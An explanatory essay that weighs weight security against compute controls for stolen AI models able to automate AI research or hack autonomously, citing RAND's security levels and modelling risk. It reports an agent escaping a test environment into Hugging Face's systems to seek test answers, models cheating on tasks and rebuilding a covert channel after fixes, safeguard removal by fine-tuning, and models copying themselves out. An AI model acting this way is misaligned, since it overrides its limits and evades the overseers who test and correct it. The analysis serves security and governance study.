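# Is compute the only barrier left after the theft of AI models that can do AI research or act on their own?

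## What a model thief gains and what still stands in the way

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the developers of most of the strongest models keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet.

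How much a theft matters depends on what the model can do. If someone steals the weights of a leading model to get help with a biological weapon, the model can explain, plan and troubleshoot, but the thief still needs the pathogen, a laboratory, people skilled in bench work and a means of delivery. A government can watch or restrict several of those. AI research and autonomous hacking, by contrast, happen entirely on computers. A thief who wants the model for either one needs chips, electricity and, for research, some data and the capacity to run experiments, but no dangerous material such as a pathogen.

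A chokepoint is an input that an attacker needs and that others can withhold. Compute, the processing power that a model runs on, seems to be the only chokepoint for AI research and autonomous action, whereas the weapon has several.

### What the copy replaces

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, is the standard account of weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. RAND singles out the weights because everything expensive about a model ends up in them. Making GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one year of work by one GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on) and reportedly cost $78 million. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Someone who copies the weights avoids these costs and also benefits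 from the training data and accumulated improvements in method that went into the model.

According to RAND, a thief needs only two more things to use the model: the compute to run it and its architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND priced the compute at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. Tokens are fragments of words, and a thousand of them make about 750 words, so a million words of output would cost about $7 at that rate. RAND does not expect the architecture to delay a thief for long, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, many employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

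The $7 figure may be too low for a thief. It is a 2024 price for text from a large provider, and a thief with a few improvised servers would pay more. An AI system that works for days also uses far more tokens than one that answers a person's questions. The figure is therefore good evidence that a thief could afford to ask the model for advice, but much weaker evidence that a thief could afford to run it as a team of researchers.

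A thief who steals a model's weights still lacks much of the technical and design know-how needed to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers this knowledge, which is scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, but no single file contains it all. The gap doesn't matter to someone who wants to use the stolen model to make a weapon, but it does to someone who wants to build a successor. A model that is good at AI research could presumably help close the gap by running experiments, which also take compute.

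### Why the safeguards stay behind

Some safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. These include filters on questions and answers, logs, and staff who close accounts. Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do so partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If a thief ran a stolen copy elsewhere, Anthropic would not see the questions and would have no account to close.

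The remaining safeguards are trained into the weights, which make the model refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, places many content and use restrictions there. A thief copies these safeguards along with the model, but can remove them with fine-tuning, a short round of further training, or by editing the weights directly. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" on open-weight models, and the same applies to a stolen model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to judge the worst case for an open-weight model by what it can do after malicious fine-tuning, but acknowledges that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate this.

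Stealing model weights is less common than what investigators call LLMjacking, in which criminals steal the digital keys that companies use to reach hosted models, then run the models at the victim's expense or resell the access. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). In another case, reported in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), someone used a stolen key to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours before the company fixed the problem. A thief with a stolen key gets the use of both the model and the chips that run it, but loses both when the victim revokes the key. Someone who steals the weights can keep them, because nobody can revoke a file, but still has to find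 chips to run the model.

### The two capabilities

AI research automation means a model's ability to do, or greatly speed up, the work of people who build AI systems. An autonomous agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February's *International AI Safety Report* that the best AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That describes the systems of 2025 and is now out of date. In July 2026 an agent driven by OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging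 Face investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions over five days, roughly two and a half of which it spent inside the company's infrastructure. The investigators believe the agent was looking for the answers to its test. OpenAI said the models involved were primarily an internal research model with reduced safeguards, which is roughly what a thief would have after stripping the safeguards from a stolen copy. One incident doesn't establish how often such an agent would succeed, but it does show that an agent can work unsupervised against a real target for days.

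Deliberate misuse looks a little less advanced. Google's threat researchers described a criminal who, after breaking into a victim's cloud systems, used one written prompt and a library of preset instructions to set up an operation that stole thousands of logins in under six hours, without anyone directing each step. But Google also said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*.

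AI research automation builds on software engineering, since much of the work of making a model is programming. In October 2026, CBS News reported a claim by Moonshot, a Chinese developer, that its open-weight model Kimi K3 is better at rebuilding software projects from scratch than two American closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim concerns engineering, but a researcher also has to choose what to try and work out what the results mean. Bengio and colleagues named AI systems speeding up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030. A thief with such a system would gain some of that acceleration.

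### Three kinds of compute

"Compute" refers to three kinds of processing that matter to a thief at different points. Training compute produces a model's weights. Inference compute runs the finished model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, including through trial training runs that may yield nothing useful.

Theft saves only the compute that went into training the stolen model. Someone using the model to help make a weapon still needs a modest amount of compute for inference. Someone running agents needs enough inference compute for every copy, for as long as the copies work. Someone automating AI research needs inference compute for the models that propose and write experiments, more compute to run those experiments and test the ideas, and training compute if they want a better model than the stolen one. A state or a gang could easily have enough compute for help with a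 weapon but far too little to automate AI research.

Selling access to a stolen model profitably has its own compute threshold. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could do it, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. That seems right, but it leaves open what the same state could do by running a few thousand copies for its own use.

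### How secure is secure

RAND also sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind them. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker class | RAND's definition | Attackers that RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
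| SL2 | OC2 | Can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | OC3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
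| SL5 | OC5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top such institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

SL4 and SL5 differ more in how badly the attacker wants the model than in who the attacker is, and the same intelligence service can appear at both levels. A model that could automate AI research is an obvious candidate for a state's top priorities, which is why SL5 comes up so often in arguments about these capabilities.

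RAND says that a system at SL3 or SL4 "can likely" stop the attacker, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim that the system does. Its sample set of measures calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where the weights also sit on a network disconnected from the outside world except when the model is in production. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

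Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still ranks protection against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures. The speaker also noted that no developer states its level publicly. OpenAI has since promised tighter controls over its weights in response to the Hugging Face intrusion.

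RAND is explicit that the scale does not settle which level a given model needs. That depends on what the thief could do next.

### What thieves have taken so far

Few cases are publicly known. In 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered, and it cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft.

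Several reports from 2026 describe leaked code and other security incidents at AI companies, but none of them confirms a theft of model weights. In September, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that code on sale looked a lot like material leaked in May from the French developer Mistral, which denied a new breach. The same month, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026). The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents in October and early November. One of them, Fireworks AI, said it had found no evidence of access to models, Infobae reported.

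Chinese companies have also trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, according to OpenAI and Anthropic, which doesn't involve taking the weights either. Alper drew that distinction in a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, and wrote that few cases of weight theft are known. The report covered letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights. The companies' answers, if they ever become public, could change what is known about such thefts.

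A short list of publicly known cases is weak reassurance, because the operations that SL5 is meant to stop are the least likely to become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

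Once a model has been stolen and can't be recovered, the obvious remaining way to keep the thief from using it for AI research or autonomous agents is to withhold compute. People who study the problem disagree about whether anyone can do that. Chips are easier to control than a file because they are physical, expensive and made by a few firms. But they are also sold or rented out across much of the world, and a thief may already own enough of them.

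## The case that compute is too weak a barrier, so security must be strongest

Some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably keep compute from a thief, especially one backed by a state. They conclude that developers have to stop the theft itself, and that a model able to automate AI research needs stronger protection than one that can only help someone make a weapon.

### Who argues for it

*When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a plan for the point at which AI makes AI research and development (R&D) ten times more productive. One commenter replied that the plan neglected security. At that point, the commenter wrote, "you strongly want state proof security (SL5) against weight exfiltration", to stop anyone copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems. The commenter added that soon afterwards the developer would need equally strong protection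 for its research methods, and against foreign adversaries secretly running the model on the developer's own chips.

The commenter was unsure what "tenfold" should mean. If AI software improves ten times faster, the case for SL5 is straightforward. If AI only supplies the equivalent of workers who are ten times faster, other bottlenecks could hold progress back, and SL5 might not be the top concern, though the commenter still wanted it.

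In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticized a change that Anthropic had just made to its ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Greenblatt had some sympathy for weaker security where the worry was amateurs making weapons, but he thought strong security was much more important for a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. He said such a model should probably trigger Anthropic's stricter ASL-4 standard.

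Greenblatt says Anthropic reasoned that theft adds little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers, and that the dangers of automating a junior researcher don't depend on theft. He disagreed on both points. A model that could do a junior researcher's work would also be fast, cheap and superhuman at some narrow tasks, so it could speed up AI research a lot, and the danger might grow if a hostile or less careful group got hold of it.

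*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers be able to stop insiders and very well-resourced attackers by the time AI agents can rapidly improve AI systems to the point of catastrophe. The paper doesn't give an SL number, but attackers of that kind belong at the top of RAND's scale. The recommendation came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government.

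### From the theft to the conclusion

Given enough chips, a stolen copy of a model can do whatever the original can. It may also do things that no customer can yet pay for, because developers use some models internally before releasing them. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes AI research five times as fast. A state that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which Banerjee thinks would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

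A multiplier of five is probably too high an estimate for the thief. OpenAI would get that multiplier by using the model with its own chips, code and staff, and a thief with a tenth of the chips would presumably get less. But even a twofold gain would be worth a lot to a country that is behind.

The next step in the argument is that the thief doesn't need a laboratory, dangerous materials or a specialist workshop. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates why such needs matter in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Musheno pictures each harmful outcome as a gate at a certain height and each attacker as someone with a partly built ladder, whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, facilities and so on. AI can add some rungs, such as plans, code and troubleshooting, but it can't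 add enriched uranium.

Biology shows that writing a protocol and carrying it out are clearly different problems. In one study that Musheno cites, nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed several stages of the work. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it used models from mid-2025, so newer ones might well help more.

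Even recent successes depend heavily on laboratories. In August 2026 researchers reported using AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesized and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses. The work required expert researchers, fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A thief with those models and some chips could have repeated only the design stage.

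Hacking has no equivalent stage. Musheno describes the models that broke into Hugging Face as climbing much of the ladder by themselves. According to a timeline he cites, weeks before that attack, OpenAI models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days. Research on AI software also happens on computers, although testing an idea can require a great many of them.

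The remaining barrier, compute, is an ordinary product that businesses, universities and governments buy and rent every day for lawful work. Police can treat possession of enriched uranium as a warning sign because few private individuals have an innocent reason to own it, but they can't treat possession of AI chips the same way. From outside the building, a cluster running a stolen model looks much like one running a licensed model.

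Some useful research also needs few chips. *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* accepts that GPUs would still be a constraint, but suggests choosing projects that don't need many. Its examples include work on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, and on the inner workings of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The scenario is hypothetical, and its author warns that it is worded more strongly than the author's actual probabilities justify. An optimizer that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, and a thief who wants a stronger model would need a larger experiment to find out. With few chips, the thief could start a research program but might not be able to finish it.

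Finally, the thief keeps the file for good. Banerjee suggests that a developer could recognize its own model by training it to give a secret response to a passphrase, then trying the passphrase on a suspect model. That works only if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it. A state that uses the copy privately gives the developer nothing to test, and even a developer that recognized its model couldn't get it back.

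The stolen copy may also improve after the theft. Clymer and colleagues compare AI agents that escape and keep improving themselves to "ticking time bombs", because they might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. A barrier that comes after the theft therefore has to hold for a long time. If, for illustration, compute controls had a 0.8 chance of stopping a particular thief in any one year, and the years were independent, the chance of their holding for five years would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In practice the barrier would probably weaken, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance. According to RAND, that requirement fell by about half every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On the other hand, a five-year-old stolen model may no longer be very useful if everyone else has much better models by then.

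If someone steals a model that can help make biological weapons, a DNA synthesis company may still refuse the thief's order, or the thief may botch the laboratory work. After the theft of a model that can do AI research, the only remaining barrier is a shortage of chips. People who think chips are too easy to get therefore want security strong enough to make up for the lack of other barriers.

### A simple model of the risk

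The comparison is easier to check in symbols:

Risk = T × B × H

T is the chance that someone steals the model over some period, say two years. B is the chance that the thief then gets past every remaining barrier to causing harm. H is the size of the harm. If better security lowers T by some amount, it lowers the risk by that amount times B × H, so the same improvement in security is worth more when B is high.

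The numbers below are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured T or B for any real model. Better security cuts the chance of theft from 0.3 to 0.1 in both rows.

| Model | Risk at T = 0.3 | Risk at T = 0.1 | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps make a weapon (B = 0.1) | 0.03H | 0.01H | 0.02H |
| Automates AI research (B = 0.8) | 0.24H | 0.08H | 0.16H |

If H is the same for both, the improvement in security is worth eight times as much for the research model. The weapon would have to cause eight times as much harm to justify equal spending.

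B can be low even if no single barrier is strong. Suppose a thief who wants to make a bioweapon has a 0.5 chance of getting the pathogen, a 0.4 chance of growing it and a 0.5 chance of delivering it. Multiplying these gives a B of 0.1, though each barrier lets through at least two thieves in five. If compute is the only barrier to AI research, it has to stop nine thieves in ten to make B that low.

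If compute controls could do that, there would be no special reason to guard research models more closely. With no change in security, the controls would cut the risk from 0.24H to 0.03H. That is a reduction of 0.21H, compared with 0.16H from better security alone. Better security would then reduce the risk by only another 0.02H, as it does for the weapon. Likewise, if security had already brought T down to 0.1, the same compute controls would reduce the risk by only 0.07H.

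The two measures are therefore partial substitutes, and much of the disagreement about them is about the value of B. Someone who puts B at 0.8 will want SL5, while someone who puts it at 0.1 may accept all the reasoning above except the claim that chips are easy to get, and reasonably prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

T is also hard to estimate. The commenter who asked for SL5 wanted a top-priority Chinese operation to have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years, which implies a T of 0.1 to 0.2 if China tries. In RAND's 2024 report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues describe such an operation as roughly comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company that one of the report's co-authors runs.

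Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had worked in formal security, thought no one could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against that for two years. This participant leaned towards limiting the damage after a theft (lowering B), but doubted that developers would put much effort into that either. Developers would first have to admit that their security would probably fail.

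### What makes a model worth stealing

The table gives both models the same chance of theft, which is probably wrong because attackers choose their targets. Banerjee's list of motives helps compare the two chances, since some motives apply to any strong model and others only to one that speeds up research.

Attackers might remove the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. They might sell it to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more, though Banerjee suspects it would be worth less if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Ideologically motivated hackers might release it publicly. A misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, might copy itself elsewhere to run unsupervised.

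The most relevant motive here is early access to an unreleased model. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model that speeds up AI research, and suggests that one without that ability may be less worth stealing. If so, the ability to automate research raises T as well as B. Under the same security, a model that only helps with weapons might have a T of 0.1 and a research model a T of 0.3. The risks would then be 0.01H and 0.24H, a ratio of 24 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

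A thief's lack of compute is limited reassurance, because the thief can sell or publish the model. A criminal gang with no data center could sell the weights to a government that has several. If hackers publish the weights, anyone with a large enough cluster can use them. The relevant B is therefore the one for whoever ends up with the model.

Greenblatt also argues that if someone steals a model for its commercial or research value, the copy may spread and could reach people who want weapons advice. Because all of a model's abilities are in one set of weights, a developer can't protect its research ability at SL5 and its weapons knowledge at SL3. The developer has to protect the whole model at SL5.

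### States that already have laboratories

The contrast with weapons seems to fail for the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. A major state already has laboratories, uranium or pathogens, trained staff and ways to deliver a weapon, so B might be 0.8 for weapons as well. The formula would then give the same level of security for both kinds of model.

Defenders of the argument can answer that H should count only the harm the theft adds. Musheno applies the same test to AI models in general, asking what risk a model creates beyond the tools an attacker already has. A state that has been building nuclear weapons for decades gains very little from a chatbot's advice about them, but it may not have an automated AI researcher. Suppose the weapons advice adds a twentieth as much harm as the research model. Cutting T from 0.3 to 0.1 then removes 0.008H for the weapons advice and 0.16H for the research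 model.

That answer works well for established nuclear powers but much less well for states partway to building nuclear weapons. Musheno cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could lower the barriers for countries that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants. It might help them arrange centrifuges, analyze reactors or procure parts. Combined with advanced manufacturing, it could in theory also make a secret program harder to detect. Such a country has the facilities to act on the advice and a lot to gain from it, so both B and H are high. If such a country might steal it, a model that helps with weapons may need security as strong as that of a model that can do AI research.

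The answer also depends on the state having no other way to get an automated AI researcher. If its own companies have built one nearly as good, or someone has published one, the stolen copy adds little and H falls for research as well.

### What else a thief needs

Besides finding compute, a thief has to set the model up, give it research tools, supervise its work and pay the electricity bill. These other requirements help a defender only if someone could stop the thief from meeting them.

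Serving software spreads a large model across many chips and manages requests to it. Anyone can download good serving software, such as vLLM, because developers wrote it for open-weight models. A thief might need to spend engineering time adapting it to an unusual architecture or another manufacturer's chips, but a stolen model that is good at programming could do part of that work.

Research code is harder to replace. Developers have private software for training models, testing them and letting agents use tools. A thief without it would have to write a substitute or start from public versions, and the model might perform worse for a while. But Banerjee expects that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too. Storing the code behind separate defenses would probably help, but the developer would then have one more thing to secure against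 theft, so this option supports the case for strong security more than it offers an alternative.

Staff matter a great deal today. Greenblatt guesses that weaker employees hold Meta back substantially, although the company has plenty of money and chips. Even in the LessWrong scenario, people choose what to work on, with each researcher supervising two to ten projects. A government can try to stop its own experts from working for a rival country, but it can't do much about engineers who already live there. The need for staff shrinks as models improve, however. Clymer and colleagues define a capability threshold at which a "handful of people with generic technical skills" would be enough, though they don't claim that any model has reached it. If one does, a shortage of researchers will no longer stop a thief.

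Electricity is essential, and using a lot of it is hard to hide. But outsiders can't easily switch off a country's power stations, and a customer who rents chips gets the power as part of the price. Controlling electricity would mostly be another way of controlling data centers.

These needs lower B somewhat, particularly for a criminal gang. If they stop three in ten thieves who have enough compute, B falls from 0.8 to 0.56, and the improvement in security removes about 0.11H instead of 0.16H. This smaller reduction is still more than five times the figure for weapons. Compute seems to be the only one of these needs that outsiders could withhold from a capable state on a large scale.

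### How a stolen researcher would cause harm

A thief who gets a stolen model running as an AI researcher hasn't yet hurt anyone. B is supposed to cover the whole path to harm, and 0.8 is plausible for getting the model running but less obviously right for the steps from there to harm.

Clymer and colleagues describe two ways research by AI might become self-reinforcing, and call both speculative. In one, AI agents improve their own algorithms and so become better at finding further improvements. In the other, a model generates training data, learns from it and becomes better at generating more. Their recommendation on security applies once agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, and they say this may never happen. If it does, H is enormous, because they define catastrophic capabilities as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of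 millions of people.

Some of those deaths would come from physical weapons, which take more than compute to make. If a thief uses a stolen model to build a better one, and the better one designs a pathogen, someone still has to make the pathogen in a laboratory. A much stronger model might find an easier recipe or persuade other people to do the work, so the old barriers might be weaker, but automating AI research doesn't remove them. The claim that a thief needs only chips fits best where the harm is digital, or where a rival state gains a military or economic lead from better AI.

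Autonomous hacking faces a different obstacle because its targets can defend themselves. Musheno reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. If defenders get strong models first and use them to fix their systems, a thief's agents will find less to break into, however many chips they run on. That would lower B without anyone having to withhold anything. AI research has no such opponent, so on this point the argument is stronger for research than for hacking.

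However, an agent that can break into servers might get around the shortage of compute by running copies of itself on them. Owners of expensive chips tend to notice when someone else is using them, so this may be a poor way to run a long research program, but it could be enough for an attack that lasts a few days.

Clymer and colleagues also see possible benefits if powerful models spread, because more people could use them for defense and power would be less concentrated in a few companies. They still advise caution at the threshold they describe, until someone has shown that society can withstand catastrophic attacks. Such caution seems reasonable for a model that might help kill millions of people, but it is less clearly right for one that only makes a rival's programmers twice as fast.

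Their paper gives only limited support to the claim that compute is a weak barrier. It describes dangerous agents as able to improve with "little compute", but defines "little" as less than 100 times what the leading developers use for training. An agent that needed 50 times as much as those developers use would meet the definition, but hardly any thief could supply that. The paper gives good reason for strong security around such agents, but it doesn't show that a thief would have enough compute to run one.

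Greenblatt himself calls compute for experiments one of the main drivers of progress in AI methods, perhaps the most important one. He finds it plausible that well-enforced export controls could cut Chinese companies' compute to a third, which he thinks would slow their progress substantially. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, he adds that the first models to outdo top experts may need so much compute to think well that a developer could run far fewer of them than earlier estimates implied. His call for stronger security still holds, since a state with a third of the chips could gain a lot from a stolen model that can do AI research. But B depends on how many chips the thief has, and 0.8 may be too high for a thief with only a few.

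## The case that scarce compute makes a stolen model worth less

A value of 0.8 for B assumes that most thieves who get the weights also find enough chips to use them. There is a serious argument that a lack of chips will limit thieves much more than that, because the newest models do their best work only with a lot of computing for each task. If so, a thief gains less from the weights than their training cost suggests, and SL5 may not be worth its cost.

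### The running bill

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the economic part of this argument. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by spending more compute on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The developer pays for pre-training once and the benefit goes into the weights, so a thief who takes the weights gets all of it. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its score on a difficult math test rose when OpenAI let it use more compute on each question. Anyone who runs the model, including a thief, has to supply that compute again for every task.

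Ord imagines that training compute for the best models stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, while the inference compute used on each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year as chips and methods improve. The thief would still have to pay the full cost of running the model, which, at the scale of a leading commercial service, would be much larger than the cost of training.

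As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute is then worth about a 25-fold increase in pre-training compute, so a thief with a hundredth of the developer's inference compute would in effect have a model trained with about a twenty-fifth of the compute.

Heavier inference also limits how many copies can run at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Suppose a developer could run a million copies before that increase, and a thief has a hundredth of the developer's chips. The increase would cut the number of copies the thief could run from 10,000 to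 100. A hundred copies programming around the clock would be very useful to a criminal gang, but they probably wouldn't help a country overtake the company it stole from, which could still run 10,000.

Ord expects extra inference to help most with long tasks and with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming. AI research involves a lot of both, so a model that automates it may need unusually large amounts of inference.

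### Why chips are easier to withhold than weights

A large running bill won't stop a thief who can easily pay it, so the argument also depends on someone being able to keep chips away from thieves. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four properties that make compute easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models.

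Compute is detectable, at least in large amounts. A supercomputer for AI contains tens of thousands of chips, and the paper calculates that one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, so an owner can cut off a hacker they notice on a chip. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Very few firms make the chips. When the paper came out, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs.

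### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Governments would track every chip and stop smuggling. Sellers would apply for a license that identified the chips and the buyer. Inspectors would visit data centers, and tamper-evident cameras would help confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and switch itself off in the wrong country. The paper presents such chip features as a supplement to export controls, one that would reduce smuggling but not end it.

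These controls are aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. For superpowers, which already have chips, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state's AI project seemed likely to give that state dominance, or to escape its control, rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting the training process, then launch cyberattacks on cooling and power, and as a last resort physically attack the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers are already in this position because data centers are hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

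Deterrence could make compute a barrier even for a state with plenty of chips. Even if the United States could not keep chips from China, it could threaten to disable the data center where China was running a stolen model to do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues worry especially about AI research with no people involved, and give the example of 10,000 copies of a model, each working 100 times as fast as a human.

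They also recommend weaker security than advocates of SL5 do. They want developers to be able to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is roughly SL3. They think stopping a superpower is implausible, and trying could take years and drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals, they say, make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

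This plan is weak because a state can only threaten a project it can find. A thief could run the stolen model in data centers that also serve ordinary customers, which a rival would have good reasons not to attack. The paper suggests inspections to tell dangerous projects from consumer services, but a state hiding a stolen model is unlikely to let inspectors in. Deterrence therefore seems more useful against a huge project to build a successor than against a few thousand copies running in secret.

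### Has training compute levelled off?

By October 2025 Ord thought that growth in pre-training had largely stopped. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier Claude model he assumed it came from. He estimated how well the newer model would have done with no more tokens than the older one used, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning. By this measure, it supplied 82 percent of the gain on hard math problems, 63 percent on advanced science questions and 92 percent on a mock math competition. On the hard math problems, better training added 6 percentage points, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28.

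That is good evidence that inference mattered a lot for this pair of models. But they came from one company in 2024 and 2025, and the test questions had short answers, unlike a research project. Ord acknowledges that outsiders can't easily separate the two effects in newer models.

Pre-training is also only one part of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on that stage as on pre-training when it made Grok 4. The thief benefits from both stages, so the theft can become more valuable even if pre-training stops growing.

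Ord is more cautious in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version of the original essay. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and he thought the rate had since fallen but couldn't say how far. He now imagined training levelling off at about GPT-5 instead of GPT-4, and claimed only that heavier inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. If that plateau keeps rising, stealing a model will save a thief more training compute.

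Developers can also use inference to train better models. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The system searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose good moves, and its developers then trained the network to predict those choices without searching. They repeated this across 29 million games. The final system had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and 3,055 without it, about the level of a human professional.

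A thief who stole that network could have played at a professional level without running a search, because the developer had already spent the compute on search during training. Ord says it is unclear whether the method will work for language models, and in October 2025 he knew of no company that had made it work. If a company succeeds, stolen weights will be worth more, which is the opposite of what his main scenario implies.

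### Do the running costs stay high?

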